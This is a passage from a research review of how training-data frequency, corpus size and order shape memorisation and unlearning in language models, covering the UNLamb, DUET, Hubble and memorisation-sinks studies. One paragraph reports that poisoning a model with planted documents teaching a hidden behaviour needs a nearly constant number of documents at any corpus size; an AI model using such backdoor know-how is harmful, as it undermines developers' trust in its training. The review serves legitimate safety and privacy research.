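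UNLamb also confounds a fact's popularity with when the model learned it. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 54 per cent on the most popular 15 per cent of questions and 5 per cent on the least popular. It therefore already knew many of the popular answers from pretraining but learned most of the rare ones during fine-tuning.

### DUET: popularity and the stage of training

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's second benchmark, DUET, which separates popularity from training stage. DUET has 28,600 questions and measures popularity by Wikipedia links. The team kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer approximately. They then unlearned the most or least popular 5 per cent of the questions about cities, both in the pretrained model and in a copy first fine-tuned on the whole benchmark. The table gives the results for NPO.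 Another language model judged whether answers were correct.

| Model and forget set | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 58% | 35% | 84% | 75% |
| Pretrained, popular | 92% | 79% | 84% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 77% | 52% | 86% | 83% |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 86% | 28% | 86% | 68% |

The popular facts lost about half as much accuracy as the rare ones in the pretrained model, consistent with the OLMo experiment, but more than twice as much in the fine-tuned copy. Gradient ascent and gradient difference produced the same reversal. Only some of the results support the paper's conclusion that popular facts are substantially harder to erase. In the pretrained Gemma model, for example, gradient ascent cut the word-overlap score from 70 to 3 per cent for popular facts and from 52 to 27 per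 cent for rare ones.

After unlearning with NPO, the pretrained Llama's word-overlap score on popular facts rose from 77 to 92 per cent, but the judge marked fewer of its answers correct. The paper reports the higher score as an improvement on these facts. Unlearning most likely changed the form of the answers, perhaps by making them shorter, which raised their overlap with the reference.

Fine-tuning on the facts beforehand made unlearning more predictable. At the same learning rate, the fine-tuned models kept 10 to 50 per cent more of their other knowledge than the pretrained ones. This is another reason to be cautious about benchmarks that add their facts by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that handle images, where knowledge of invented faces and landmarks, added by fine-tuning, collapsed much faster than knowledge of real ones.

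The fine-tuning method also mattered. The team's main experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. NPO lowered the word-overlap score on popular city facts to 36 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning, but the same NPO setting left it at 99.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters. Fine-tuned facts may therefore have seemed easy to forget partly because the team added them with LoRA.

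Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the unwanted facts before unlearning them, because this makes unlearning more stable. For hazardous knowledge, that seems unwise without a relearning test, which DUET doesn't include. The extra training could strengthen the knowledge, and a low score afterwards might only mean that the model has stopped giving answers it still stores.

### Methods that adjust to difficulty

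If some facts need stronger unlearning than others, the strength could be varied, but UNLamb shows why the right setting is hard to choose. When Borisiuk and colleagues unlearned the rarest 15 per cent of facts with gradient ascent, one learning rate left 94 per cent of the forget score. Doubling it lowered the forget score to 2 per cent, but also lowered the retain score from 98.5 to 4. The recommended method also changes with the size of the forget set. For popular facts, they suggest NPO when removing a tenth of the questions and gradient ascent when removing 15 per cent. This looks more like a description of their runs than a rule others could follow.

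Other methods estimate difficulty from the model itself. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes an approach called RUM, which splits the forget set by how strongly the model has memorised each item. Those memorisation scores take a lot of compute to calculate. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that takes less compute, based on how much the probability of a text changes after a small change to the model's parameters. A text whose probability barely changes should be hard to unlearn.

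Cheng and Agarwal (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use the paths that information takes through the network to predict how hard an item is to unlearn. Easy items relied on short paths in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on longer paths that reached the late layers. The paper doesn't establish whether frequent facts use the longer paths. OLMo would be a natural model to check this with.

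*FaLW* (2026) adjusts the strength of unlearning for each example during the process. Its method, designed for classifiers, uses unseen examples from the same class to estimate the range of probabilities a model would give to an example it had never seen. It weakens the unlearning as a forgotten example's probability approaches that range. SimNPO also varies the strength from one example to another, and *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced it, compares its effects on strongly and weakly memorised data. SimNPO did not close the frequency gap in either of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments.

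None of these methods uses counts from the pretraining corpus, although a developer unlearning its own model would normally have them.

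## Copies, corpus size and order: the Hubble models

Researchers counted copies of training text well before anyone related the counts to unlearning, because models are most likely to recite text that is repeated many times in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Over 1 per cent of the unprompted output of models trained on such data was copied word for word from the corpus. Models trained on the deduplicated corpus emitted memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

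Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. It also grew with model size and prompt length. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that methods for detecting memorised text did little better than chance on sequences that occurred only once, and recommended deduplication on privacy grounds.

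Deduplicating a whole corpus shows that copies matter, but not how many copies of a particular text make a model memorise it. Counting copies of existing text doesn't settle this either, because the most repeated sentences are also the most famous. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exact counts in the public corpora of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Loss clearly reflected exposure only above roughly a thousand copies, and the sentences repeated that often were lines such as the openings of well-known novels. A low loss on such a line could come from the copies or from the many other places where people quote, discuss and imitate it.

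### Random insertion

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the number of copies themselves. Their eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model size and corpus size, they trained a standard version and a perturbed version. The perturbed version was trained on nearly the same text in the same order, with extra documents inserted. These included 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

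Copy counts were assigned at random, so passages with 256 copies are on average no simpler or more famous than passages with none. If the perturbed model consistently predicts the copied passages better, the copies must be the cause. The standard model provides a check because it trained on none of the inserted texts and should predict both groups equally well.

Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that the crawl would not add uncounted copies. The inserted text made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one, and it did not lower the models' general performance. They also trained three models that each received only one category of insertion (copyright, privacy or test questions). These models memorised their texts about as well as the model that received all three categories, so the categories had little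 effect on one another.

### How many copies a model needs

One way to measure memorisation is to take a text that the model trained on and a similar text that it didn't, and guess that the one with the lower loss was in the corpus. The table shows the AUC, which is the share of pairs for which this guess is correct, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Random guessing would score 0.5. The texts are passages from little-read books.

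| Copies | Passages, 1B | Passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Passages, 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The last column stays close to 0.5, as expected if the draw was fair. In the perturbed models, a single copy had almost no effect on the loss, but the effect of 256 copies was unmistakable. The 8B model reached 0.73 on passages at 16 copies and the 1B model at 64, so the larger model needed about a quarter of the copies with eight times the parameters. Increasing model size therefore offsets some of the benefit of deduplication.

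How much a model seems to have memorised also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies changed the loss, but word-for-word completion improved only with 16 or more. Models reproduced some details only when the prompt gave enough context. Given the rest of a biography, they could complete the person's unique identifier, a random string of characters, but they could not produce it from the name alone. For this reason, Wei and colleagues treat all their measurements as lower bounds on memorisation.

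The OLMo experiment on real facts left open whether frequency itself matters or only the fame that comes with it. The random draw also helps separate these two effects. At equal numbers of copies, the 1B model memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8B model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. Fame itself therefore adds little to the memorisation of exact passages. Facts may behave differently, since a famous fact also appears in many other wordings.

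### Dilution

Deduplication removes copies of a passage, while *dilution* keeps them and adds other data, so that the copies make up a smaller share of the corpus. A passage with 64 copies appears 0.64 times per billion tokens in Hubble's smaller corpus and 0.128 times per billion in the larger one. The larger corpus would need 320 copies to match the share in the smaller one.

At the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every task. One likely reason is that the copies were further apart, so the model had more time to forget a passage before it was trained on it again. A passage with 64 copies appeared about every 750 parameter updates in the shorter run, which had 48,000 updates, and about every 3,700 in the longer run, which had 238,500.

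Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Their results support the direction of this relationship, but two corpus sizes can't show that 320 copies in the large corpus would have exactly the same effect as 64 in the small one. The text's share of the corpus, the spacing between copies and the length of training all changed together.

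Dilution may explain why Hubble's results seem to conflict with Nik Khah's. In OLMo-2 1B, loss barely distinguished sentences with 100 to 999 copies from near-identical sentences with none (an AUC of 0.57), while Hubble's 1B model reached 0.73 on passages with 64 copies. OLMo-2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Hubble's longer run. As a share of the corpus, Hubble's 64 copies correspond to 512 in OLMo-2, and its 256 copies to 2,048. Nik Khah's famous lines had a median of about 1,200 copies and an AUC of 0.83, which falls between Hubble's results for 64 and 256 copies. The agreement is only rough, because there were twelve famous lines, all much shorter than Hubble's passages.

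A developer who wants a model to memorize less of a particular text can remove duplicates or enlarge the corpus, and removing duplicates usually takes less compute. Deleting 51 of 64 copies cuts the text's share of the corpus about as much as making the corpus five times larger, and training on five times as many tokens takes about five times as much compute. Enlarging the corpus also works only if the new data doesn't contain the text. Adding more of the same web crawl will probably add more copies, so the text's share may hardly fall.

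Some risks don't depend on a document's share of the corpus. Wei and colleagues cite Souly and others, who found that poisoning a model, which means planting documents that teach it a hidden behaviour, takes a nearly constant number of documents whatever the corpus size. Removing exact copies also leaves reworded ones in place, and Hubble models trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed personal details.

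### Early text and late text

According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training dynamics, early experiments with the Pythia models suggested that training order did not affect memorisation, but later work with better methods found that it did.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of order by training six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens each, with all the copies inserted during one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not retained the texts. When they came only in the last quarter, the model retained more of the texts than a model that saw the same copies spread over the whole run.

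Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show that memorisation rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked when they stopped and then declined. With density and update size ruled out, the best explanation for the difference between early and late text is that the model had little training left in which to forget late text, whereas it trained on 75 billion tokens of other text after the first quarter. Packing the copies into a quarter of the run made them four times as dense, but density was the same for early and late text. Update size can't explain the difference either, because the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the run and late copies therefore changed the model less than early ones.

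Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in pretraining. Developers commonly do the opposite with specialised text, giving it extra weight during midtraining at the very end of pretraining, where this experiment suggests a model will retain it best. The advice is also harder to follow for a capability learned from documents scattered throughout training than for a batch of personal records.

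The timing runs establish only that the final model no longer shows the early text, not that the text has been removed. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes forgetting as two processes on different timescales. During new training, the model first loses access to old facts in general, and each individual fact erodes only slowly. A model that has lost only access might recover the text after brief fine-tuning. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) similarly reports that some email addresses a model had stopped revealing became extractable again when later training text shared sequences of words with them.

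A relearning test could show whether Hubble's first-quarter model retains anything from the text inserted early in its training. A tester could fine-tune both that model and the standard 1B model on some of the inserted biographies, then ask both about the rest. Better answers from the first-quarter model would mean that it does. Wei and colleagues didn't run this test, but all the models and data it needs are public.

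### Rules that fade during pretraining

The Hubble models' memorization of early texts weakened after the copies stopped. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found that a model can also lose something it has learned while its training data still contains evidence for it. They trained models with 11.5 million parameters and tracked their learning of a simple rule of English, that "she" usually follows a girl's name. After the words "Sue cried because", a model that has learned the rule gives "she" a higher probability than "he", although "he" is more common overall.

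One model trained on web text followed the rule on 94 per cent of new test sentences by update 925, but on almost none by about update 3,500 of 4,400. The change was not visible in the training loss. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories in which "she" follows girls' names far more often than in web text.

Li and Sreedhar measured the competition between the two pronouns as the average, over sentences with girls' names, of

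$$\log p(\text{she}) - \log p(\text{he})$$

In the two web runs where this measurement was reliable, the margin fell below zero within 100 updates of the collapse in accuracy. The models still chose "he" correctly after boys' names, so they had not lost the ability to use pronouns. A more frequent pattern, the general preference for "he", had displaced the rule. The name's gender also became hard to read from the models' internal activations at the point where they predict the pronoun, so the change was not limited to their output.

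Because the two corpora differ in many ways, the researchers also edited the text that shows each rule. In TinyStories they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. Changing about 44 per cent of cases did not destroy the rule, but changing all of them destroyed it in all three runs. The effect was more gradual for the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. As they changed more instances of "an" to "a", final accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 67, 49, 29, 13 and 0, while unrelated grammatical skills survived.

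Li and Sreedhar also tried the reverse edit, adding documents with girls' names followed by "she" to the web corpus, but accuracy did not recover, even at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories. Putting all the extra documents before the usual point of collapse didn't help either. In one run, the model followed the rule perfectly while it was training on these documents and lost it after they stopped, much as Hubble's models lost the early passages.

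The failure of extra evidence to restore the rule doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. The added documents competed throughout with ordinary web text that favoured "he", and they used different names from the test. A relearning test would train the model on the relevant text without that competition. Nobody has run one on these models, so the rule could still return quickly. The successful edits also taught the model the opposite of the rule, which is different from leaving the evidence out. Li and Sreedhar warn that data filtering could accidentally leave a model without rare rules, but their direct edits don't test that.

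Model size also limits the comparison. In the public Pythia models, the rule collapsed in the smallest versions but survived in those with at least 410 million parameters. All the Hubble models are larger than that, yet they still forgot passages seen early in training. A rule that later training data continues to support may fade for different reasons than a passage that never appears again.

### Unlearning passages copied 256 times

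Wei and colleagues also tried to unlearn some of the inserted text. They used the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens and chose book passages and biographies that it had seen 256 times. Half of these texts formed the forget set, and the model was supposed to retain the other half, the Keep set. Because the two sets contained similar texts, a method had to remove particular texts without affecting others like them.

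They compared RMU, which scrambles activations, with two other methods. Representation Rerouting pushes the activations on forget-set text away from their original directions, and SatImp gives different tokens different weights in the forget loss. They scored passages by the average log-probability per token, and biographies by how often the model chose the right continuation from a list. Ideally, the model after unlearning would match the standard model on the forget set and the original perturbed model on everything else.

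No method achieved this at any setting. As the forget-set scores moved towards those of the standard model, the scores on the Keep set and on similar texts that had never been inserted also got worse. The paper shows the shortfall only in plots, but the pattern is the same for passages and biographies. The task was to remove particular texts, but the methods made the model worse at that whole kind of text. Using the Keep set instead of general Wikipedia text as the retain set didn't solve the problem, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

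SatImp came closest to the target. It was also the only one of the three methods that updated all of the model's parameters, so the wider update, as well as its loss function, may explain its advantage.

The target for biographies may be slightly too strict. The standard model was trained on none of the inserted biographies, whereas a true oracle would have been trained on everything except the forget set. Perturbed models predicted even unseen biographies better than standard models did, because they had learned the format from the others, and an oracle would probably have the same advantage. The damage to the Keep set still counts as a failure, because the oracle would have been trained on that set.

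### Less to remove, or easier to remove

Fewer copies, a larger corpus and an earlier position all weaken memorisation, but they don't necessarily make unlearning more effective. If a model has barely memorised a passage, an unlearning method has little to remove, so its success doesn't show how well it removes knowledge. At the extreme, *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* counts an example that the model never memorised as unlearned from the start, because the model would make the same predictions without having trained on it.

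Repeating a text would make it harder to remove only if repetition did more than strengthen the model's memory of it. For instance, two passages might start with the same loss, but the one with more copies might take more unlearning to remove, cause more damage to other text in the process, or come back sooner.

Krishnan and colleagues' results with invented biographies hint at such an effect. Before unlearning, their models answered questions about frequently and rarely mentioned people with similar accuracy, yet the facts about frequently mentioned people survived unlearning better. But the models may have memorised those facts more strongly to begin with, because similar accuracy can hide differences in the probabilities a model gives to the correct answers.

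Hubble's unlearning tests can't show whether repetition makes knowledge harder to remove as well as stronger, because they cover only texts with 256 copies and measure only what the model outputs afterwards. An experimenter could test this with the two 8B Hubble models. A passage with 64 copies in the smaller corpus and one with 256 in the larger corpus have similar shares, at 0.64 and 0.512 copies per billion tokens. The experimenter could pick passages of each kind that start with the same loss, unlearn both groups to the same level and run the relearning test on each. If the 256-copy passages were relearned faster, repetition would make knowledge harder to remove.

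## Why repeated ordinary text is hard to cut out

The Hubble passages that Wei and colleagues tried to unlearn were ordinary prose, and so were the passages they wanted to keep. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) offers an explanation for the damage that followed. It argues that a model recites ordinary text with the same parts of the network that it uses for language in general, so cutting out one harms the other.

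### Stories and random strings

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 344 million parameters on children's stories from TinyStories. The training data contained 20,000 stories that appeared once and another 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second version of the data, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story.

They then tried to remove the memorised text by switching off neurons, the units inside each layer. One method, *pruning*, trains a mask that selects the neurons to switch off. Another, *integrated gradients*, ranks neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's predictions of the text. The researchers measured removal by how far the loss rose on the memorised text, and damage by how far it rose on new stories.

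Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively and with little damage to the model, but it removed less of the natural stories and did more damage. Pruning worked poorly on both kinds of text, and it also did more damage when used on the natural stories.

The forgetting scores probably exaggerate the contrast. A model can partly predict a story it has never seen but can only guess the tokens of an unseen random string, so forgetting can raise the loss much further on a random string. The damage to new stories doesn't depend on those scores, so it is better evidence of *entanglement*, the use of the same parameters for unwanted and wanted abilities. To recite a story about a lost dog, a model needs names, pronouns, the past tense and knowledge of how such stories end, all of which it also needs for other stories.

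An earlier experiment also supports this. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models with and without a set of inserted texts. The model that had never seen the texts still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had memorised. Models also usually memorised longer stretches of natural text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled, as one would expect if they rely partly on general language ability to reproduce memorised text.

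### Why training reuses general features

Ghosal and colleagues also explain entanglement theoretically, using a two-layer linear network. In their setup, the network can memorise a text either along a new direction that no other text uses or by slightly shifting the directions it already uses for general predictions. They prove that gradient descent, in the idealised limit of very small steps, does not reach the solution that memorises the text only along the new direction.

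The proof relies on a known property of such networks. From a suitable starting point, training arrives at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that memorising the text requires a change of size d. A single new direction adds d² to the sum. If the network already uses k directions and spreads the change evenly over those and one more, the squares of the changes add up to only

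$$(k+1)\left(\frac{d}{k+1}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{k+1}$$

With nine existing directions, that is a tenth as much. The change also interacts with the existing weights, but the proof assumes these are small enough not to cancel the reduction.

The argument makes entanglement plausible, but it doesn't establish Ghosal and colleagues' claim that entanglement is "inherent to current training methods". The proof assumes that some spread-out solution still fits all the other text, and it covers only a very simple network.

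Two later studies separated recitation from general ability better than that wording suggests. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) identified the parameters that contributed most to memorising a sample of passages in Pythia models. Setting a tiny share of them to zero stopped the one-billion-parameter model from reciting the passages and changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in the attention layers, whereas Ghosal and colleagues had switched off neurons only in the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

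However, the test was whether the model could continue a passage word for word from its first 32 tokens, and such recitation is easy to disrupt without removing what the model has memorised. When Huang and colleagues slightly changed the prompts after unlearning with gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that a small model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent. Eichin and colleagues say it is unclear how their edit affects robustness and other predictions.

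*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) edited OLMo-2 7B by removing the weight directions that mattered least, on average, across a broad sample of text. The edit suppressed recitation even of passages the researchers had not targeted. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. It may therefore be possible to remove recitation in bulk without much harm to general language ability, but not without harming factual knowledge. The edit also doesn't help a developer who wants to remove one passage and keep another.

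### Random strings take longer to unlearn

With gradient ascent, random strings are slower to unlearn than ordinary text, even though removing them does less harm. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, 2024) trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on English and German sentence pairs. They added groups of 512 ordinary pairs and groups of 512 random ten-character strings. One group of each kind appeared once, one ten times and one a hundred times. They then unlearned one group at a time.

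After one pass of gradient ascent, the model's loss on the random strings was still only about half its loss on random strings it had never seen, but translation quality had barely changed. The ordinary sentences became improbable much faster, and translation quality fell too. Similar training sentences also became less probable, although the researchers had not targeted them. This fits the entanglement account, since an update that changes shared features will quickly raise the loss on both the target and similar text.

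Similar sentences that the model had *not* trained on were almost unaffected, so some of the damage may be to other memorised text rather than to general language ability. A retain set might have limited the harm, but Baluta and colleagues did not use one.

Sentences with more copies were memorised more strongly before unlearning, even when the researchers swapped which sentences appeared once and which a hundred times. The paper states that unlearning more memorised or more difficult examples does more damage. But when the researchers sorted sentences by how hard they were for a model that had never seen them, the harder ones had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality. At a hundred copies, the harder sentences were also memorised more strongly, because the model had more to learn about them. The damage from unlearning may therefore depend on how unusual a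 text is as well as how often it appears, and the number of copies alone is a poor guide to it.

### Facts from the same paragraph

A fact can also become entangled with other facts near it in the training text. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tests this with 862 facts about 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned models on the facts in different arrangements, then used gradient ascent or a *task vector* to make the models unlearn some of the facts. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.

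The table gives a score for the trade-off between forgetting and retaining, where higher is better. A score of 0.5 means the model loses the facts it should keep as fast as the facts it should forget.

| Arrangement in training, and target | Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B, task vector | Gemma 2 2B, gradient ascent | Gemma 2 2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, single facts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
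| Mixed paragraphs, single facts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mixed paragraphs, whole paragraphs | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One sentence per fact within a paragraph, single facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Unlearning one detail about a person hardly worked when a paragraph combined it with others in the same sentence. Giving each fact its own sentence restored much or all of the lost effectiveness, with the facts and unlearning methods unchanged. The whole-paragraph row is harder to compare, because its forget set contained everything about ten people rather than 100 scattered facts.

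The researchers suspect that a model trained on such paragraphs links all the details to the person's name, so that an update aimed at one detail affects the others. They worked only with fine-tuned models, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown. If the effect carries over, it will be hard to remove someone's address but keep information about their career, because biographies on the web routinely mention both in one sentence.

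### Forcing repeated text into its own neurons

If ordinary training entangles memorised text with everything else, a developer could try to keep the two apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried a straightforward method adapted from gradient routing. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorisation group and a general group. Repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and all other stories updated only the general ones. After training, they switched the memorisation neurons off.

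The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly worse loss on new stories, even before the researchers switched anything off. One reason is that the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made up about 39 per cent of the training sequences. The design withheld the ordinary grammar and vocabulary in those stories from these neurons, along with the details to memorise.

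Switching off the memorisation neurons then made the loss on new stories even worse, and the harm grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause *co-adaptation*. Only repeated stories could change the memorisation neurons, but those neurons contributed to the output on every story, so the general neurons learned to predict well with that contribution present. For example, if the right output is 10 and the memorisation neurons add 2, the general neurons learn to supply 8. Switching off the memorisation neurons then leaves an output of 8 instead of 10.

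A second theorem, for a simplified linear version of this design, shows that the stripped model must differ from one that never saw the memorised text. The guaranteed difference at first grows with the number of training steps since the text last appeared. So it is not enough to store a text in known neurons; the rest of the network must also learn to work without them.

### How memorisation sinks work

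*Memorisation sinks* are neurons that the model uses only for some texts. In the small experiments, 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP layer were shared and always on, and the other 30 per cent formed a pool of sinks. Each story's identifier seeded a random choice of 30 per cent of the pool, so the same story always switched on the same sinks. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, this means about 2,870 shared neurons and a pool of 1,230 sinks, of which about 370 are active for each story. Different stories switched on different but overlapping sets, so the pool could be far smaller than the number of stories.

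Each story, repeated or not, updates all the active neurons, so both the shared neurons and the story's own sinks begin to memorise it. Later training on other stories partly overwrites this. All of those stories update the shared neurons, but only about 30 per cent of them update any given sink, so the sinks lose less of what they learned. When the first story returns, its sinks already predict part of it, which leaves a smaller error and so a weaker push on the shared neurons to memorise it. Over many repetitions, the memorised details build up in the sinks and fade from the shared neurons.

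The rotation also limits co-adaptation. Any given sink is off for most stories, so the shared neurons cannot come to rely on it.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified layer. If a text appears k times in N training steps, their bounds on how much of it a group of neurons holds have the form

$$\gamma\left[k\,a - (N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\,b\right]$$

Here γ is the learning rate, ε measures how similar other texts are in their inputs to those neurons, and a and b are constants. The number p is the share of other texts for which the neurons are on, which is 1 for shared neurons and 0.3 for sinks. The constants differ between the two bounds, so the proof guarantees more memorisation in the sinks only if p is small enough. In the experiments, a p of 0.3 worked best and isolation failed at 0.7. The N − k term may also help explain why the Hubble models memorised less when more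 data separated the copies.

Measurements on Pythia support the idea that other text overwrites repeated passages. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from the rest of the training data tended to counteract the memorisation of passages with more than five copies, especially in the lower layers. The effect was much weaker for memorised passages that were rarely repeated.

### Results and the need for identifiers

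On TinyStories, the model with its sinks off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. The model with its sinks off had a higher loss on them, about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so its shared neurons still held part of the text.

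The larger experiments used a 360-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a web-based corpus, and the rest was 5,000 TinyStories documents, each repeated many times. In both models, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models that saw each story only once. A developer can thus repeat scarce, useful text for its general benefit and later discard much of what the model memorised from it. However, these runs were short. Olmo 3's pretraining was about 3,000 times as long as the larger run.

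To prevent memorization instead of removing it later, *Apertus* (2025) trained two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a loss that skips some tokens. It reports no sign of verbatim recall, even of passages repeated up to 128 times.

Sinks work only if the copies of a text carry the same identifier. Isolation held up when repeated stories had a wrong identifier 10 per cent of the time, but it was much weaker at 50 per cent. In the larger runs, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from the document's exact tokens. Exact copies get the same hash, but a copy with a different page header gets a different one and switches on different sinks. Near-copies were common in Olmo 3's web documents, so identifiers in a real corpus could easily be wrong too often for good isolation unless the developer first grouped similar documents.

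### Whether the text comes back

*Memorization Sinks* does not test relearning and leaves resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. Since the shared neurons kept part of the memorised text, fine-tuning on some of the stories might well have brought back others.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan repeated the test a year later in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), using a new design that ties each set of sinks to a source, such as an article or a group of related documents. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. They then turned off that source's sinks, fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. It relearned at about the same rate as a model trained without the books, while an ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered within ten steps.

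This is a much better result than most unlearning methods achieve, but the Harry Potter sinks are still in the model and only switched off. Anyone with the weights and the identifier could switch them on again. To prevent this, a developer who publishes the weights would have to set those neurons to zero, which would also affect every other source that uses them.

In the paper's Wikipedia model, each of about 6 million articles uses 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 per layer. Deleting one article's sinks would remove about one of the 100 sinks used by any other article. Deleting the sinks of 100 unrelated articles would remove about 72 per cent of the pool, if the random choices overlap as expected. Ghosal and colleagues tested removal by switching to the sinks of the most similar source, which avoids this problem but requires control over how people run the model.

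Switching off one Wikipedia article's sinks removed facts that only that article contained and left facts that also appeared elsewhere. Retraining the model without the article had the same effect. That is the right outcome for a publisher's takedown request, but not for a hazardous subject that many sources describe, because the shared neurons learn whatever those sources have in common. To remove such a subject with sinks, a developer would have to group its documents into one source before pretraining. The paper does not test removal requests that cut across the chosen sources.

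## Capabilities mixed into pretraining survive later fine-tuning

Memorisation sinks confine a text to chosen neurons by design. Ghosal and Raghunathan also worked on *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether ordinary training can give a capability its own parameters, provided that some of the relevant text is already in the pretraining mix. The study aimed to make capabilities last. If a developer trains a model to follow instructions and a customer then fine-tunes it on legal documents, the model may follow instructions less well. Researchers call this unintended loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

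### Three stages of training

The smaller models in the study have 135 million parameters. The team pretrained them on about 10 billion tokens of the web corpus C4, then trained them on a target capability, either knowledge of music (from the MusicPile corpus) or instruction following (from FLAN). In the third stage, they used 200 million tokens to fine-tune each music model on chemistry text or instructions, and each instruction model on chemistry text or music.

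Some models also saw the second-stage data during pretraining, in at most one pass. Feng and colleagues call this *early exposure*, where "early" means before the second stage, not at the start of pretraining. The largest music dataset, at 300 million tokens, made up about 3 per cent of the pretraining text, and the smallest about 0.3 per cent. Unlike the Hubble passages that faded once exposure stopped, this material usually appeared again in the second stage.

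*Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports the same benefit from a mixture of a few per cent. It also studies specialised text and instruction tuning, and compares early mixing with the same two techniques, dropout and replay. A progress report on the Feng project, Feng's *Resistance to Forgetting*, gives a similar figure of 3 to 4 per cent. The two papers are almost certainly versions of one project, so they aren't independent evidence.

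### Equal after the second stage, unequal after the third

In the first experiment, the researchers varied the early dose of music from nothing to the whole dataset, then ran the second stage until the loss on unseen music text stopped falling. The early dose made almost no difference to this final loss. But after they fine-tuned all the models on chemistry, those with a larger early dose predicted music better.

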